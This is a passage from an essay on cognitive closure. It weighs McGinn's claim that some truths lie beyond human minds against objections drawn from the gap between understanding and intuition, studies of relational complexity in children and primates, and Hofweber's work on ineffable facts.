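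Such cases make it less clear what "a type of mind" includes. A person who grew up alone would have no concept of an electron either. If McGinn means a brain without books or teachers, nearly all of science is beyond human minds. If he means a brain with everything that other people and machines can give it, he has the much harder task of showing that no future tool or training could help.

### Having a true theory and making sense of it

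Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of closure. *Representational closure* is the inability, even in principle, to produce the true theory of something. *Psychological closure* is the inability to grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn claims that people are representationally closed to the link between brain and consciousness, but his evidence is mostly that any such link seems baffling.

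People can use a theory that they don't find intuitive. In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition of two locations. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can state the theory and make accurate predictions with it. People can also feel that they understand a false theory, as those who learned Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy did. What seems intelligible changes over time. It once seemed absurd that the earth moves, or that creatures too small to see could kill a person.

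This is a strong objection to McGinn's argument from bafflement, though Vlerick and Boudry claim only that his argument fails, not that people can understand everything. An intuitive grasp of a theory is also different from the ability to use it. A student who has memorised the equations of quantum physics has a true theory in one sense, but a physicist can apply them to a new problem and say what would follow if one of them were different. Vlerick and Boudry require something like the physicist's ability, since they hold that understanding needs a connected network of accurate beliefs. A defender of McGinn could say that people will never have this ability in the case of consciousness, but would need evidence other than the feeling of mystery.

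### Following each step and grasping the whole

People who think paper and computers can overcome these limits face a related difficulty. If a proof has 10,000 lines and each line follows from two earlier ones, someone can check it by considering only three lines at a time, which is well within human limits. After a few weeks, she knows that the theorem is true, but she may still have no idea why it is true or which of its assumptions matter.

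Halford and colleagues describe an experiment in which young children learned that a red block goes above a green one and a green block above a blue one. Some children built the tower, which they could do by placing green on blue and then red on green. Others had to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher, which meant putting the two facts together. Four-year-olds found this much harder than building the tower. A child can therefore build the tower correctly, step by step, without being able to foresee how it will turn out.

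A mathematician who understands the long proof can do more than check it, but she doesn't hold all 10,000 lines in mind either. She remembers perhaps five or six main ideas, knows how each one works, and can fill in the details when she needs to. If that is what it means to grasp a proof, then time, good notation and good teaching can all help people do it, and the gap between following a proof and grasping it is not fixed.

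Grasping a thought might instead mean being aware of all its connections at once. Writing the connections down doesn't make this possible beyond about four variables, because the rest are on the page and not in the reader's awareness. A being that could relate ten variables at once might see immediately how ten factors combine, while a person would have to work through tables for an hour. The person could learn every fact about how the factors combine and use those facts correctly, but she would lack the experience of seeing them together. A small capacity would then restrict experience more than knowledge, much as blindness restricts the experience of colour more than knowledge about it.

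### What people and monkeys would have to share

McGinn's analogy works only if people share, at least in a milder form, whatever prevents monkeys from understanding electrons. One example might be a limit on relational complexity, the number of variables a mind can relate at once. Halford and colleagues concluded in 1998 that some monkeys can respond to a property of a single object, such as being an apple, while chimpanzees can also match relations. Shown two identical objects, a chimpanzee could choose another identical pair over a pair of different objects. If people are just a few variables further along the same scale, other beings could be further along still.

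But only chimpanzees that had learned to use symbols passed that test, which suggests that training with symbols extends a mind's capacity. Researchers have since reported similar matching by baboons and crows, so the ranking of species is less clear than it seemed. The chimpanzee result fits Dennett's view better than McGinn's. If monkeys fail mainly because they lack language, teaching and writing, we can learn little from their failure about creatures that have all three. Even if they fail because they can relate too few things at once, people can get round that limit by chunking information and writing things down, which monkeys apparently cannot do.

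The analogy better supports the more modest claim that some truths may be beyond human thought. Philosophers call a truth *ineffable* for a creature if the creature could never think or express it, and Thomas Hofweber asks in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2018) whether any truths are ineffable for people. In an article for Oxford University Press (2017), he points out that a squirrel cannot represent the fact that Greece has an economic crisis. People can think more than squirrels can, and other beings might be able to think more than people, so it is reasonable to doubt that humans are the first creatures able to think everything. This doesn't identify anything humans cannot think. As Demircioğlu says, if the world doesn't depend on human minds, parts of it *may* be beyond them, but showing that any actually are requires further reasons.

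### Whether a closed mind could tell

When the four-state device loses count, nothing in it registers the mistake, because it is in the same state at depth 4 as at depth 1. With a fifth state that means "too deep", the device could switch to that state at depth 4 and stay there. It would then register that the brackets had gone beyond its limit, but not how deep they went. A mind can therefore sometimes detect a limit without overcoming it, as people do when they realise they have lost track of a long sentence. But the device can do this only because it recognises the extra brackets as brackets.

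A mind might have no warning that some facts are beyond it. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis, part 2*, compares people to whole numbers that, if they could think, might suppose there were no other numbers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so beings who used only these operations would never notice that any numbers were missing. Mathematicians call a part that is self-contained in this way a sub-algebra. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), Hofweber argues that the facts people can represent probably form something similar. If so, the missing facts would make no difference to ordinary inquiry and would matter only when people asked what reality as a whole is like.

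McGinn instead describes a case in which people can ask a question but cannot reach the answer. Similarly, the question of what 1 divided by 2 is uses only whole numbers, but its answer is not a whole number. Bafflement is thus compatible with closure, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A monkey is closed to electrons without being baffled by them, and many people have been baffled by problems that somebody later solved.

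A long history of failing to answer a question is also hard to interpret. The question may be beyond human minds, it may rest on a mistake, or nobody may have had the right idea yet. McGinn accepts that failure alone settles little. In a review of his book in the London Review of Books, Fodor observed that problems that seem hopeless sometimes change completely when somebody has a good idea.

Fodor also asked how an explanation that only God could understand would differ from no explanation at all. The example of the monkey suggests an answer. Electrons help explain why lightning strikes a tree, even though no monkey in the tree could understand the explanation, and they did so before anyone had thought of them. People can tell that the monkey is missing an explanation because they understand both the monkey and the electrons. To tell whether they were missing one themselves, they would need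 help from a mind that understood more than they did, and they might not be able to follow what it told them.
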